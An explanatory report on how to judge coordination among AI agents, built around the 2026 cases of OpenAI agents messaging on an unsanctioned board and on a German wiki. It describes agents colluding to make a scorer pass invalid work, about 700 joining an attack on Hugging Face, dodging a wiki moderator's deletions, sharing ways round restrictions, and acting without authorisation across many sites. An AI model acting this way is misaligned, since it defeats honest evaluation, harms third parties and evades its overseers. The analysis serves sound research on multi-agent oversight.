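# Human-level coordination in messages between AI agents: how it is judged and what it shows about general capability

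## What is meant by human-level coordination between AI agents?

Human-level coordination between AI agents means that several AI systems organise joint work, by writing to one another, about as well as people would. OpenAI, Anthropic and others often split a large assignment among several agents to finish it sooner, The Indian Express reported in an article on what agents write to each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some people who studied those messages thought they showed a jump in capability. Whether they were right depends partly on what "human-level coordination between AI agents" means, and several words in that phrase are imprecise.

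### Agents and their records

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can work on a task over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls this software the agent harness and points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and the model together. The same is true of tests of groups of agents. If twenty agents work together smoothly, that may be partly because an engineer gave them a shared folder and a rule about who may write to it.

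A transcript records an agent's actions during one run, the results it received and, where available, its written reasoning. This reasoning, which a model writes out before it acts or answers, is called its chain of thought, and The Indian Express describes it as notes to self. A message log contains only what agents wrote to one another. A reader can see requests and replies in the log, but usually not why an agent made a request or whether it used the reply.

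An agent's statement that it has finished a task doesn't establish that it has. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The same applies when an agent tells other agents "my part is finished." Outcomes alone also leave out a lot. The UK government's AI Security Institute usually reports the share of tasks that an agent solves, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that pass rates can obscure important nuances if nobody also reads the transcripts.

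### Coordination

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey of work in computer science, economics and organisation theory, defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition deliberately covers rivals as well as partners, and computer programs as well as offices, so one can apply it to AI agents without first deciding whether they want or understand anything.

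When three workers in a job shop need the same machine, they depend on a shared resource, which they can allocate by first come, first served, by fixed time slots, by a manager's decision or by bidding. A handover creates a different dependency. An engineer planning the manufacture of a car part cannot start until she receives the designer's drawing, and the drawing has to be in a form she can use, so a standard format is itself a coordination device. Splitting a task also creates a dependency because the parts have to add up to the goal, as when a manager breaks a company plan into jobs and delegates them. This kind of dependency can also arise without a manager. Malone and Crowston note that people sometimes realise that what they are already doing would, with small additions, serve a new common goal.

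Agents face all of this in their own work when two of them edit the same file, when one waits for another's test results, and when several divide up a codebase.

Malone and Crowston remark that good coordination is often nearly invisible, and that people notice coordination most when it fails, for instance when their plane sits on a runway because the airline cannot find a gate. This makes coordination hard to judge from messages. A group with a good rule for the shared machine has little to write about, so thousands of messages may be a sign that the rule is bad.

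Agents usually communicate in one of a few arrangements. A lead agent can receive the assignment, hand parts of it to helpers and assemble the results. Peers can divide the work among themselves without a lead. Agents can also post to a shared board, where the others can read and use their notes even after the writer has stopped running. A system can combine these arrangements. Wijk and colleagues report that on the July board, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments while agents that happened to have the same task formed their own teams.

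Malone and Crowston describe mathematical models, from long before language models, that suggest the trade-offs between ways of assigning tasks to processors in a network. If a central decision-maker collects all the information and assigns every task, coordination takes little communication, but the system is more vulnerable when a processor fails. In a market, whoever has a task announces it to everyone, potential takers bid, and the announcer picks one. Such markets survive failures much better but need far more communication. How closely groups of language-model agents follow these models is an open question, but a lead agent running out of budget halfway through a task would be the kind of failure to which the centralized arrangement is vulnerable.

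### Common ground and convention

A message helps only if the receiver understands it as the sender meant it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term common ground for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that joint action depends on. Two pianists playing a duet must have the same piece in mind and keep adjusting to each other's tempo.

For information to be common ground, two parties must both have it and know that they both have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately to say so, both men know she is coming, but neither has been told that the other knows. If she sends one email addressed to both, her visit becomes common ground between them. A post on a shared board resembles the joint email, provided that the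 agents read the board.

Clark and Brennan call the process of establishing common ground "grounding". Its criterion is that the partners mutually believe they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. People look for positive evidence of this, such as a partner repeating back part of a book's identification number or giving a fitting answer to a question. A message log can preserve both kinds of evidence. A request that gets no reply, or an irrelevant one, is weak evidence of coordination, however well it is phrased.

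A convention is a shared way of doing something that members of a group follow because others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, Americans drive on the right. The left would work equally well, but once everyone else keeps right, no driver has a reason to deviate. Lewis's full definition also requires that everyone expects everyone else to conform, and that this is common knowledge. Critics find the definition too strict. Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few of them still send any.

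Lewis's account is useful for agents because it considers why they conform. If every agent in a group opens its messages with the same tag, they may be following a convention. They may also all run on the same model, which tends to produce that tag, and would then write it even if they had never seen one another's messages. Newcomers switching to the tag after reading the board would be better evidence of a convention than uniformity alone.

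### Which humans, which task, which measure

"Human-level" says little until one names the people, the task and the measure.

People's abilities vary widely, so the meaning of "human-level" depends on which people are used for comparison. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes a similar ambiguity in the stronger term "super-human", which could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any single human or all of humanity together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, instead recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks. Each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, at least two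 people attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard. A system could comfortably outperform the typical adult and still fall well short of the better of two specialists.

Both standards are about individual people, but coordination is something that groups do, so the natural comparison is with a human group. Evaluators then have to choose between novices who have just met, experts who have never worked together and a practised team. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. It asks for this because outsiders cannot interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing what kind of experts they were, and the same reason applies to tests of coordination.

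A description of the task includes the conditions under which it is done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for people and systems to work from the same instructions, in the same response format and with the same tools. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same computing and time budgets, and the same AI model to write their code. Equal conditions are harder to arrange for groups, because people need sleep and a human team cannot add hundreds of members in a day. A tester can restrict people to the agents' narrow text channel or let each side work in its usual way, and this choice may change the results considerably.

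The comparison also depends on how much effort people put in, since careless human answers make the machine look better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a review of tests of language understanding, concluded that claims of superhuman performance lacked adequate grounding. Among other things, it recommended that researchers train and motivate their human participants properly.

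Whether agents match humans also depends on the measure. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, a calculation that Anthropic uses to explain consistency. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A human team that succeeds in 80% of its attempts does slightly better than this agent per attempt, but a tester who allowed the agent three attempts and the team only one would report the agent well ahead, at 98% against 80%. Coordination can also be measured by time to completion, cost, the amount of duplicated work, or readers' ratings of the messages.

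A tester could check the claim that a group of agents finishes a particular software project as often, on the same budget, as four professional engineers who have worked together before.

### Three claims that run together

When people call agents' messages human-level, they may mean that the messages look like a human team's, that the messages made the group more effective, or that the behaviour shows general capability. Each of these claims can be false while another is true, but it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

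The claim that agents' messages resemble those of a human team is a claim about text. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) listed this claim first, under the words "They built an organization", and described a hierarchy, a "new boss" and management rules. Supporting such a claim requires the message log, or a fair sample of it, and several readers who label the messages independently by written rules and mostly agree. The test would be better if messages from a real human team were mixed in and the readers did not know which were which. Vocabulary can also make the resemblance seem stronger without readers noticing. Critics cited by The Indian Express object that human names and motives make AI systems sound more sophisticated than they are, and "boss" is a journalist's word for an agent that sent out assignments.

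Showing that messages make agents more effective requires a comparison with the same agents doing the same task without messages, or with a single agent given the same total budget. Agents can sound like a human team without achieving anything together. The Indian Express describes a dinner for 22 tech founders and investors in New York, during which 14 of their agents held a parallel debate in a chatroom. The agents introduced themselves, made offers and challenged one another. "They didn't achieve anything, but it was fascinating to watch them try," said one of the owners. Conversely, agents might divide up work very efficiently using a string of codes that no human team would write.

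A group's success is not enough to show coordination either. If each of 100 agents independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even if they exchange no messages. Wijk and colleagues had a better reason for crediting the July board with real gains. They judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability likely could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and shared what they learned. This judgement is informed by over a thousand transcripts, but it is still an estimate of what single agents would have done.

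General capability means competence that carries over to many unrelated tasks. SC Media reported that Eric Wallace of OpenAI said his team had observed a "Cambrian explosion in intelligence" when it studied the agents' communication. This infers intelligence directly from messages. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* uses the bar exam to explain the problem with such inferences. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, performed at human level or better on the exam, but this did not mean that it could practise law as well as a human. The exam is informative about people because their results go together with other abilities. The same may be true of a well-run project thread, which suggests that the person who ran it could run the next project as well. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so researchers have to show that the link also holds for them.

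Showing human-level coordination would take good results on many unrelated tasks, with unfamiliar partners and under more than one harness. It would also require separating ability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). Agents that suddenly begin to organise may have gained a new skill, or may already have had it and only now met a situation that called for it.

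## What did the agents' messages in the 2026 incidents contain?

The agents on the July 2026 board mostly shared information and asked one another for help. Less often, they assigned work, reserved shared files or told other agents to stop. Wijk and colleagues studied the messages at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, so they could often compare a message with the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

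On 4 September, other researchers published a separate collection of messages that agents had posted on a little-used German wiki. The collection is public but doesn't include the agents' reasoning.

### How the July board started

Two OpenAI employees said at a security conference in August that the company's agents had begun writing to one another in May, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*. One agent had left files on a service that OpenAI used to store software packages. Another asked there whether anyone had found a missing file, and other agents replied. Some agents later assigned work to one another or left scripts so that another agent could continue their work. OpenAI deleted the messages in early July, when it rebuilt the service after an outage, but two days later agents found another way to post.

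The July messages came from agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given flaw in a given program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents that began looking for other ways to pass usually had impossible tasks.

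One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, noticed that other agents were using the same service. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it posted a request for help:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The letters "zz" put the message at the top of the list that other agents saw, because their usual tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order. HELP gives the type of message. PHASEONE comes from the name of the program in the agent's task, and ARV010841 identifies the flaw the agent had to use. NO_CONSUMER describes the problem, which is that no other part of the program uses the output of the faulty code, so the flaw has no effect elsewhere. SEEK_IDEA is a request for suggestions.

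Wijk and colleagues remark that this message seems hard to understand without more context, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. They suggest that agents running on the same or similar models and working on similar tasks already shared much of the context, which Clark and Brennan would call common ground. So the agents' use of such short messages isn't good evidence that they were skilled at communicating.

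Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about 22 each, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. More agents joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own post had inspired the others.

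### What kinds of messages they sent

Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries on the board by searching the text for patterns, mainly the label at the start of a message. Their counts for 7 to 13 July are as follows.

| Type | Count | Typical labels or contents |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | ANSWER, REPLY, INFO, IDEA, THANKS |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | ASK, HELP, REVIEW |
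| Results | 6,716 | RESULT, DONE, OFFER |
| Coordination | 3,810 | HOLD, CLAIM, PLAN, VETO |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | posts by scripts that agents had set up |
| Files | 5,161 | programs, data and notes, mostly compressed |

The published totals differ. The headline figure is over 70,000 messages and files. The five message types in the table add up to 70,288, or 75,449 with files. Elsewhere, Wijk and colleagues count 63,363 "semantic messages", which equals the sum of information, questions and results alone. Another 75,169 entries fit none of the types, and most are probably stray pieces of files.

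If the total is taken to be 70,288, 53% of the messages shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and 5% were coordination. The 5% figure is probably much too low for coordination in Malone and Crowston's broader sense. For example, a message beginning with ANSWER in which an agent accepted a job was counted as sharing information, and an offer to take over part of another agent's work was counted as reporting a result. At least 24,778 messages were also in the form of replies naming their sender or recipient, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that their strict search rule missed many more.

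The subject of the messages changed over the days. In the first hours, agents mostly worked together on valid solutions to their tasks, although they weren't supposed to collaborate. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to make the automated scorer pass them whether or not their solutions were valid. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic was about an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents took part, hoping to find information there about how the scorer worked.

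### Names, replies and files

Since anyone could post, agents needed a way to tell one another apart. They chose handles, often built from a task number, and put them in their messages along with a reply address. Once Wijk and colleagues had most of the transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that a handle usually referred to one agent throughout.

The format looks like a convention in the sense discussed earlier, and some evidence suggests that it didn't simply come from the model. Other ExploitGym agents had started a different board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's first post, and the two messages that Wijk and colleagues quote from that board have hyphens between the words and no "zz". So similar agents with similar tasks used a different format on another board. But two messages are a small sample, and that board may have listed its entries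 in a different order, which would have made the "zz" prefix pointless there.

On the morning of 9 July, agents began to share files. An entry could hold only a short string of text, so the sender cut each file into numbered pieces, about 190 on average, and the receiver put them back together. Many agents wrote scripts to send and import files this way. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files in the whole copy of the board, which runs to 19 July, and could reconstruct 4,489 of them. The other 1,366 (23%) were incomplete or corrupted. In some cases the sender seems to have stopped partway through.

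### The handover

That same morning, roughly ten hours after the board began, a newcomer wrote to PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the second half of its name. Its message began:

`zzASK_PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841_OS0829_EXACT_DUP_NEW`

`ASK` marks a question, and the two handles name the sender and the recipient. `OS0829` appears to be the time, 08:29, since another agent's message from 21:13 carries the code `OS2113`. `EXACT_DUP_NEW` means the sender was a new agent with exactly the same task. The sender then asked for the other agent's full notes, mentioned that it had a large budget left, and promised `WILL_CREDIT_AND_COLLAB`, meaning it would give credit and collaborate.

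PHASEONE10841 had less budget left. It reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file with its findings and current projects. PHASEONE[big] read the file, noted that its predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, and decided not to inspect it again.

In the handover, PHASEONE10841 also told its successor, as a fact, that a scorer would read the agents' transcripts and fail any agent that had not solved the task in the intended way. Agents had concluded this from reading the paper about ExploitGym. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

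### Assignments and volunteers

PHASEONE[big], the agent that sent hundreds of assignments, reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." It tried to prevent this duplication in its assignments. One suggested that the recipient take two parts of a job while PHASEONE[big] took four others, and added AVOID_DUP. Others listed work that different agents were already doing, so that the recipient would leave it alone.

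Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents.

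The board had a prominent organiser, but most assignments came from elsewhere, and much of the activity needed no assignment. The investigators used an analysis agent to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It recorded an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for 25 of them, and an interest in the scorer for 97. An agent could have several reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. Still, many agents seem to have read about the work and joined without being asked.

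One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because it fell outside the agreed scope. If this explanation is right, OpenAI had at least partly taught the model to take assignments, and only the particular arrangements were new.

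PHASEONE[big] appointed long-running agents to recruit volunteers for the experiments that put an agent's own task at risk. The recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and tried to persuade them. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. The agent that first proposed another type of experiment did not give in to such arguments. It cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit to the others.

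Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit bargains, in which one agent offered a service in return for the same service. They did not notice agents trying to get work out of the others while contributing nothing.

### Mailboxes

By the evening of 9 July the board held so many entries that even listing them had become unwieldy. At 21:13 UTC an agent called AIC71C created a separate mailbox where other agents could leave it messages. It announced the mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever left a message in it.

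About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same idea, probably without knowing of the earlier attempt. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, it noted that this was "not the existing convention" and that it might introduce a new one. It then made an inbox and asked others to use it. Within minutes it tried to reply to agent 23619B through an inbox that 23619B had never made. When this failed, it went back to posting on the main board. Around five hours after that, 23619B wrote to 23619E's inbox, and by 11 July each of them had one.

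Inboxes then appeared elsewhere on the board. One agent looked at an unfamiliar agent's inbox seven minutes after it appeared, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case the investigators found of an agent copying the idea. They could tell from the agent's chain of thought, whereas a message log would have shown two similar inboxes whether the agent had copied the idea or reinvented it.

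Wijk and colleagues count 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. AIC71C's mailbox had been much like the ones that caught on, and it may have failed to spread only because of who happened to read the announcement.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents working on the same files could easily spoil one another's work. They began to name an owner for a shared item and to post HOLD when others should leave it alone. They used STOP to halt an action and VETO to object to one before it happened.

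Asking for objections before acting sometimes worked well. One agent considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the plan. In other cases the results were mixed. One team waited and announced a countdown before acting for an absent owner, while another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step.

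Many agents also ignored holds. One agent noticed this and decided to keep respecting a hold anyway. Another found that someone had changed shared files after it posted HOLD, so a job it had planned would now run the wrong thing. It decided to change the files back and post a VETO. Breaking a hold mostly caused trouble for others rather than for the agent that broke it, and nobody on the board could punish that agent.

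Holds and vetoes also depend on knowing who issued them. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had `accidentally_impersonated` another agent because of "handle confusion" and had set off an unwanted response. Another agent reasoned that anyone could post under any name. An agent called CDA23 then announced that permission for future actions would need a signature.

To create a digital signature, the sender signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature against a public key that the sender has posted. If the signatures on two messages match the same public key, the holder of the same private key signed both. This doesn't show who the holder is, so an impostor could have claimed a name by posting a key first.

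According to Nextgov, one of the OpenAI employees said that the agents had considered signing their messages. Wijk and colleagues found that nineteen agents went further, posting public keys between 07:33 and 09:51 UTC on 13 July and sending 429 signed messages by the end of the day. CDA23 sent 90 of these, and three agents signed only one message each. Some recipients checked the signatures, but at least one agent did not. It asked itself whether it should verify a signature, ran the related script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation.

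### False alarms and a missed goal

The agents' environments sometimes reset without warning. The agents tried to work out why, partly because they thought they could make use of a reset. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but sensibly dropped the idea after several agents reported resets when memory wasn't short. Their forecasts were less careful. On 9 July, with very little evidence, one agent told a team to prepare for a wave of resets. It was wrong, as others soon pointed out. Another agent later predicted a wave and persuaded several others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't arrive when predicted.

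An agent called 53927 volunteered to try to cause a reset and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew more worried, until one posted `CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST`. The warning made agents more cautious about forcing resets.

Some agents also set up automatic alerts that were meant to appear on the board when the scorer checked their work. Several set off their own alerts by accident and apologised for the confusion. Wijk and colleagues found 351 messages that looked like these alerts, but they expect most were not genuine. Resets also caused confusion, because they could wipe an agent's recent memory while its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

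During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the group never reached its main goal of finding a general way to make the scorer pass impossible tasks. Much of the effort went into getting round the check that OpenAI had apparently never implemented. Better division of labour would not have helped much with this, because the agents needed to find out whether their shared belief in the check was true. Wijk and colleagues also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

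At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended these runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The effect of losing the coordinators cannot be separated from the effect of losing so many ordinary members at the same moment, so the drop does not show that the group depended on its leaders.

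### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the public internet for traces of AI agents and found them on DseWiki, an old German site for programmers. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Willison (2026) lists the main dates from their report. Agents began posting collections of links there on 24 May, and a moderator deleted some of these on 2 June. Activity suddenly grew on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. It stopped on 22 June, except for some final activity on 1 and 2 July.

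24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, a Bulgarian article based on a report by the German news agency dpa, gives a count of about 18,000 posts, while Fortune (2026) gives more than 15,000 edits. The higher figure may include posts on other sites.

These agents had the ordinary task of looking up information on the web. According to 24 Chasa, the questions came in several rounds, and the agents had much less time to answer from the second round onwards. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to tell one another which questions might come next. Willison notes that they left answers there too. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their work.

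Like the agents on the July board, they invented names for themselves. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half of the names seemed to refer to OpenAI, for example "OAIResearchMar26". The researchers think the dates in such names differ because each agent had been told a different random date.

On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a notice with the address of a backup page, whose name began with ZZZ so that the moderator would reach it late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains the "zz" on the July board. This is possible, although the letters delayed deletion on the wiki and moved a message to the top of a list on the July board. Wijk and colleagues suggest a simpler origin. When PHASEONE10841 first looked at the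 service, it may have seen an entry that happened to begin with "zz" and copied the prefix.

A link between the two cases would matter because the July agents could not have remembered the wiki. Willison suspects that training may have taught later agents which wiki to use. Later agents could have learned a prefix in the same way, in which case the convention would have passed from one group to the next through the model itself, without a message. Nobody has confirmed this.

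The researchers had the posts and the public server logs, but no chain of thought. They inferred that the agents came from OpenAI because of the names, because much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and because OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site. They inferred the agents' purposes from what the agents wrote, but could not tell whether the tasks belonged to training or to a test. Outsiders can check this work because the researchers published the data and Willison turned it into a searchable database. Wijk and colleagues had to study the July messages on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact what they published.

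On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). 24 Chasa adds that the company did not comment on the details of the researchers' analysis, so their account of what the agents were trying to do remains an inference. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI had earlier said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach.

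The evidence is weaker for other sites. Volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds were just a handful of posts, and many were not independently confirmed. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

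The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later attributed test edits on several of its sites to OpenAI's agents. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* quotes OpenAI's reply that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was helping to analyse the activity. The reply does not fully confirm the attribution. By October OpenAI had told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

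## How can the sophistication of messages be scored from a transcript?

Sorting messages into questions, answers and assignments doesn't show how sophisticated they are. Wijk and colleagues had mapped the basic types of message on the July board after their second visit to OpenAI, but they were very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On their third visit they had nearly all the transcripts. They ran an automated search for team structures and coordination but did not have time to use much of what it found, so their account of how well the agents coordinated rests largely on examples.

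Researchers can score the sophistication of messages with a method borrowed from the study of human conversation. They decide what to label, write down the rules, draw a random sample, have at least two readers label it independently, and check how closely the readers agree. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for conversations between patients and clinicians. Human coders follow a written codebook and record which behaviours occur, how often, how well and when. Coding a half-hour recording takes 60 to 90 minutes, and a second person codes only 10% of the transcripts.

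Suppose a researcher wants to know how well the July agents managed the files they shared.

### What to label

The researcher could label single messages, exchanges or whole episodes. Single messages are the quickest to label, but they reveal little. For example, a message that begins with HOLD shows that an agent wanted others to leave a file alone, but not whether they saw the message, had any reason to touch the file, or obeyed.

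An exchange is a message and its replies. On the July board, an agent called 9180 asked another, LIBRAW42535, to share work that LIBRAW42535 had apparently claimed to have finished. LIBRAW42535 replied that its work concerned a different program, offered to review 9180's attempt, and listed what 9180 should send. Anyone who read only the request would think 9180 had asked the right agent, but the reply shows that 9180 was mistaken and that LIBRAW42535 corrected the mistake.

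An episode covers everything agents did about one dependency, from when it arose until they dealt with it or the record stopped. For a shared file, an episode might run from the first HOLD until the owner releases the file. Episodes take the longest to label because the reader needs the transcripts of several agents, but most judgements about sophistication need that much context. Yang and colleagues met a similar problem when they had an AI system code clinical conversations. Of the cases the system set aside for human review, 65 carried a note that a single utterance was not enough to judge the whole encounter.

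The researcher next writes a coding scheme. Each label needs a definition, a few examples, some near misses, and a rule for doubtful cases. Readers try the scheme on episodes that will not be in the final sample, and the researcher revises it where they disagree. After that the scheme has to stay fixed, because otherwise the researcher could keep adjusting the definitions until a favourite episode scores well.

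Wijk and colleagues also used a coding scheme, though a very simple one, when they counted coordination messages by their opening labels. A computer can apply it to the whole board and get the same result every time, so it is good for counting. But it counts a sensible veto the same as a pointless one.

### Seven marks of sophistication

The marks in this table are a proposal that draws on the ideas of dependency, common ground and convention introduced earlier. Researchers would have to check that readers can apply them consistently.

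| Mark | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests fit what the receiver knows | The sender asks an agent that has the information, and includes what that agent needs in order to answer | The sender asks for something the receiver cannot know, or has already posted |
| Agents take up answers | The asker changes its plan or drops a line of work | The asker says thanks and carries on as before |
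| Agents keep commitments | The promised action follows, or the agent says in time that it cannot do it | The agent quietly does something else |
| Agents notice dependencies | An agent waits, warns or adapts before its work collides with another's | Agents overwrite one another's files or repeat finished work |
| Agents repair misunderstandings | Someone points out an error and the others change what they do | The error stays in circulation |
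| Conventions spread | Newcomers adopt a practice after seeing it | An agent announces a practice and nobody uses it |
| Delegation has follow-up | The sender looks at the result and acts on it | The sender hands out work and never returns to it |

For each mark, readers record whether the agents showed it, failed to show it, or had no opportunity to. The last option is important because agents that never misunderstand one another cannot show that they repair misunderstandings. It also applies to Agent 53927, which promised to report on its attempted reset and then stopped running, though a reader with only the message log would probably record a broken promise.

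The handover from PHASEONE10841 clearly shows an agent taking up an answer, since the successor read the notes and decided not to repeat an inspection. The evidence is often less clear. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of errors in discussions between agents, found that the initial mistake was not always the main problem, because agents sometimes received a correction or new evidence during the discussion and still did not update their final answer. So a reader who finds a polite acknowledgement has to check what the agent did next.

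*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) takes a related approach and classifies failures by the stage at which a joint task went wrong. The stages include grounding (establishing shared facts), querying (asking for missing information) and integration (putting the pieces together). A failure counts against a stage if the relevant mechanism is absent. For example, in 109 cases in one spatial task, agents moved without confirming the layout. A reader can check for a missing confirmation without judging how clever the agents sound.

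Follow-up is easy to miss because it can come hours after the assignment. On 11 July, PHASEONE[big] asked another agent to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the agents' own tasks. It warned that there was probably no link and asked for a report even if the search found nothing. The agents with this assignment found no link, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest in the attack. A reader would probably credit PHASEONE[big] for both the request and the follow-up, although Wijk and colleagues point out that its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

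Conventions cannot be scored from the inventor's message. AIC71C and 23619E both announced their mailboxes clearly, but only 23619E's came into use. A convention's score therefore describes the group rather than the skill of the agent that announced it.

The marks don't depend on whether the agents were right or their project was a good one. The July agents coordinated a lot of work around a check that OpenAI had apparently never implemented. They might score well on dependencies and delegation but still fail on repair, because the false belief persisted among them.

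### Length, jargon and words of command

Message length is a poor guide to sophistication, because agents may need more words when they share less context. The number of entries on the July board is no better a guide, because most entries were pieces of files.

Jargon is not a sign of sophistication either. It can save space once everyone knows what it means, but it can also make a guess look like a fact. Agents on the board called the scorer `STRICT_CAUSAL`, meaning it would check how an agent had reached its answer. The term was short and precise, and new agents picked up the idea quickly, but the check it described apparently did not exist.

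The same goes for military and office vocabulary. The July agents wrote GO, HOLD and `SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW`, and their reasoning mentioned owners, teams, lanes and deadlines. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often talked and reasoned "as if they were highly coordinated", which leaves open whether they were. Language models can learn these words from human writing and use them even when no other agent acts on them. An agent can write the same HOLD message on any board, but it has an effect only if others stop when they read it.

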